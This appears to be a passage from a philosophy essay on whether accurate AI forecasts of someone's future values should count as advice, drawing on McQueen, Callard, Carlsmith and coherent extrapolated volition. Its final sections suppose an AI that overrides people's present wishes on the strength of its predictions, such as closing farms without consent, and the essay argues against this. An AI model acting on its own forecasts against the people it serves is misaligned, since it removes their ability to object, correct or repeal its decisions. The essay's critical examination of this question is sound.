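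In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen bases his advice to decide by present values on a person's practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that the person has and endorses. In one example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her, but she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this is reason enough to go. Similarly, someone who loves family life and caring for others has reasons to have a child, while someone who loves spending long stretches alone, travelling regularly and devoting themselves to a career has reasons not to.

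McQueen also thinks that a child who asks why her mother had her deserves a better answer than "to find out what it would be like." Maya's answer would hardly be better if she said that an AI had predicted she would be glad to have had a child. She could give a good answer if she cared about family life, but at present she doesn't.

McQueen's argument is weakest on how values change. Someone might object that Julia can't use her current identity to judge which choice will fit her later values, because her identity could be different afterward. McQueen replies by asking why it should matter now that her values may later change in ways she can neither control nor predict. But a correct forecast would let Maya predict her later values, and like Erik with his theme park trip, she presumably cares now whether her later life will suit her. McQueen therefore gives Maya a good reason not to obey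 the forecast, but doesn't show that she can ignore it.

Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* gives the later self more authority, at least for people who are trying to become that self. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music and doesn't yet. The student can't say exactly what is good about it, since that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that she acts in anticipation of a value she only partly grasps. The student judges her efforts by the standard of the music lover she hopes to become, so if she falls asleep during a symphony, she sees it as her own failure rather than the composer's. On Callard's account, people who become parents acquire a parent's values in a similar way, through a long process rather than a single decision.

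A correct forecast could be good advice for someone like this student. If the AI told her that another year of classes would lead her to love Brahms, it would be telling her how to get something she wants. But Maya isn't trying to become a mother, and the accuracy of the forecast can't give her that aspiration. The forecast might prompt one, for instance if she noticed during a visit that she envied her sister a little. Her later self's values would then have some claim on her, because she would have begun to want them.

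Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about idealized selves. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns, correctly, that reading it would convert him too. Afterward he would say that the book had shown him a more compelling way to live, but now it looks to him like brainwashing. The accuracy of the forecast doesn't settle whether he should read the book.

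Carlsmith thinks that no procedure for improving a person can settle such questions with complete authority. If a person's values are just whatever the right procedure would produce, no independent fact makes one procedure right. He suggests treating hypothetical selves as candidate advisers and deciding how much to listen to each. A friend was upset that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self.

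Carlsmith thinks that some choices would still be mistakes, though he admits that he hasn't fully worked out how a choice that creates a value can avoid being arbitrary. For example, spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake if none of the plausible improved versions of him would want to do it. Wide agreement among possible selves can therefore support fairly strong advice. Maya's possible selves agree about many things, but not about whether she should have a child.

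### Maya's appointment

The forecast deserves Maya's full attention as evidence. If she has been avoiding parenthood because she fears resenting the child, learning that she wouldn't could reasonably change her mind. She can also learn from it what sterilization would rule out, which she might want to know even if she doesn't intend to have a child.

How much it also counts as advice depends on the rest of the forecast. If Maya would be equally glad to have stayed childless, it gives her little guidance, as in the case of the twins. If the AI correctly predicted that she would bitterly regret the sterilization within five years, she would have a serious reason to wait. She already cares about not being miserable, so she doesn't need a mother's values to recognize that reason.

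Maya should still get her appointment if she wants it. A forecast of approval can't justify overriding a person's choice, as the example of heroin shows. If a friend of Maya's were about to start taking heroin every day, the harm might justify stopping him, even though he would come to approve of taking it. In a case like this, later approval neither permits nor forbids an override.

Maya could give the AI more authority herself. She might tell it to delay any irreversible medical decision by a month if it predicted regret, much as the young Russian arranged to bind his older self. The AI could then refuse to book the appointment today, but its permission to refuse would come from her earlier consent. The forecast would only determine when that permission applied.

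### Acting for many people

An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would act on forecasts of what people would want, not just report them. Where those forecasts differ from what people want now, the AI would override their current wishes. This looks harmless in the diamond example because Fred would consent so readily that little seems lost if the AI acts without asking him.

Suppose instead that 70 per cent of people now want to keep eating meat, but the AI correctly predicts that after fifty more years of growing up together, nearly everyone would regard it as they now regard segregated buses. The AI could publish the forecast and its reasons, or recommend that governments begin to phase out farms. It could also close the farms tomorrow, if CEV permitted that. Closing them might be right, but the best reason would be what happens to the animals, not the forecast. If the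 AI correctly predicted that the same fifty years would make people indifferent to cruelty, few of us would want it to act on that forecast.

A good reply on behalf of CEV is that Maya can decide for herself without deciding for anyone else, but a rule for a whole society will always go against someone's wishes. Laws override people's wishes every day, and requiring everyone's consent would leave everything as it is, including things that are very bad for people who have no say. So overriding some present wishes can't always be wrong at this scale.

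But a law's authority depends on more than the accuracy of the people who wrote it. In a democracy, people can argue against a bill, vote out the government that passed it and repeal it if it turns out badly. CEV would give these powers mainly to extrapolated people, who would determine what the AI does and whether it should rewrite its own procedure. Someone who objects today may be told, truthfully, that a wiser version of her has already agreed. She can't question that version, and she couldn't understand its answers if its reasons were at what Yudkowsky calls long distance.

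Bostrom's principle is least helpful here. The objector may accept that the AI knows far more than she does about what she would come to think, and still ask why that should settle what happens to her now. An AI could respect this objection by proposing changes and waiting for people to accept them, at least when waiting wouldn't cause serious harm to others. This would be slower than acting on its forecasts alone, and some of the people who refused would later wish they had accepted.
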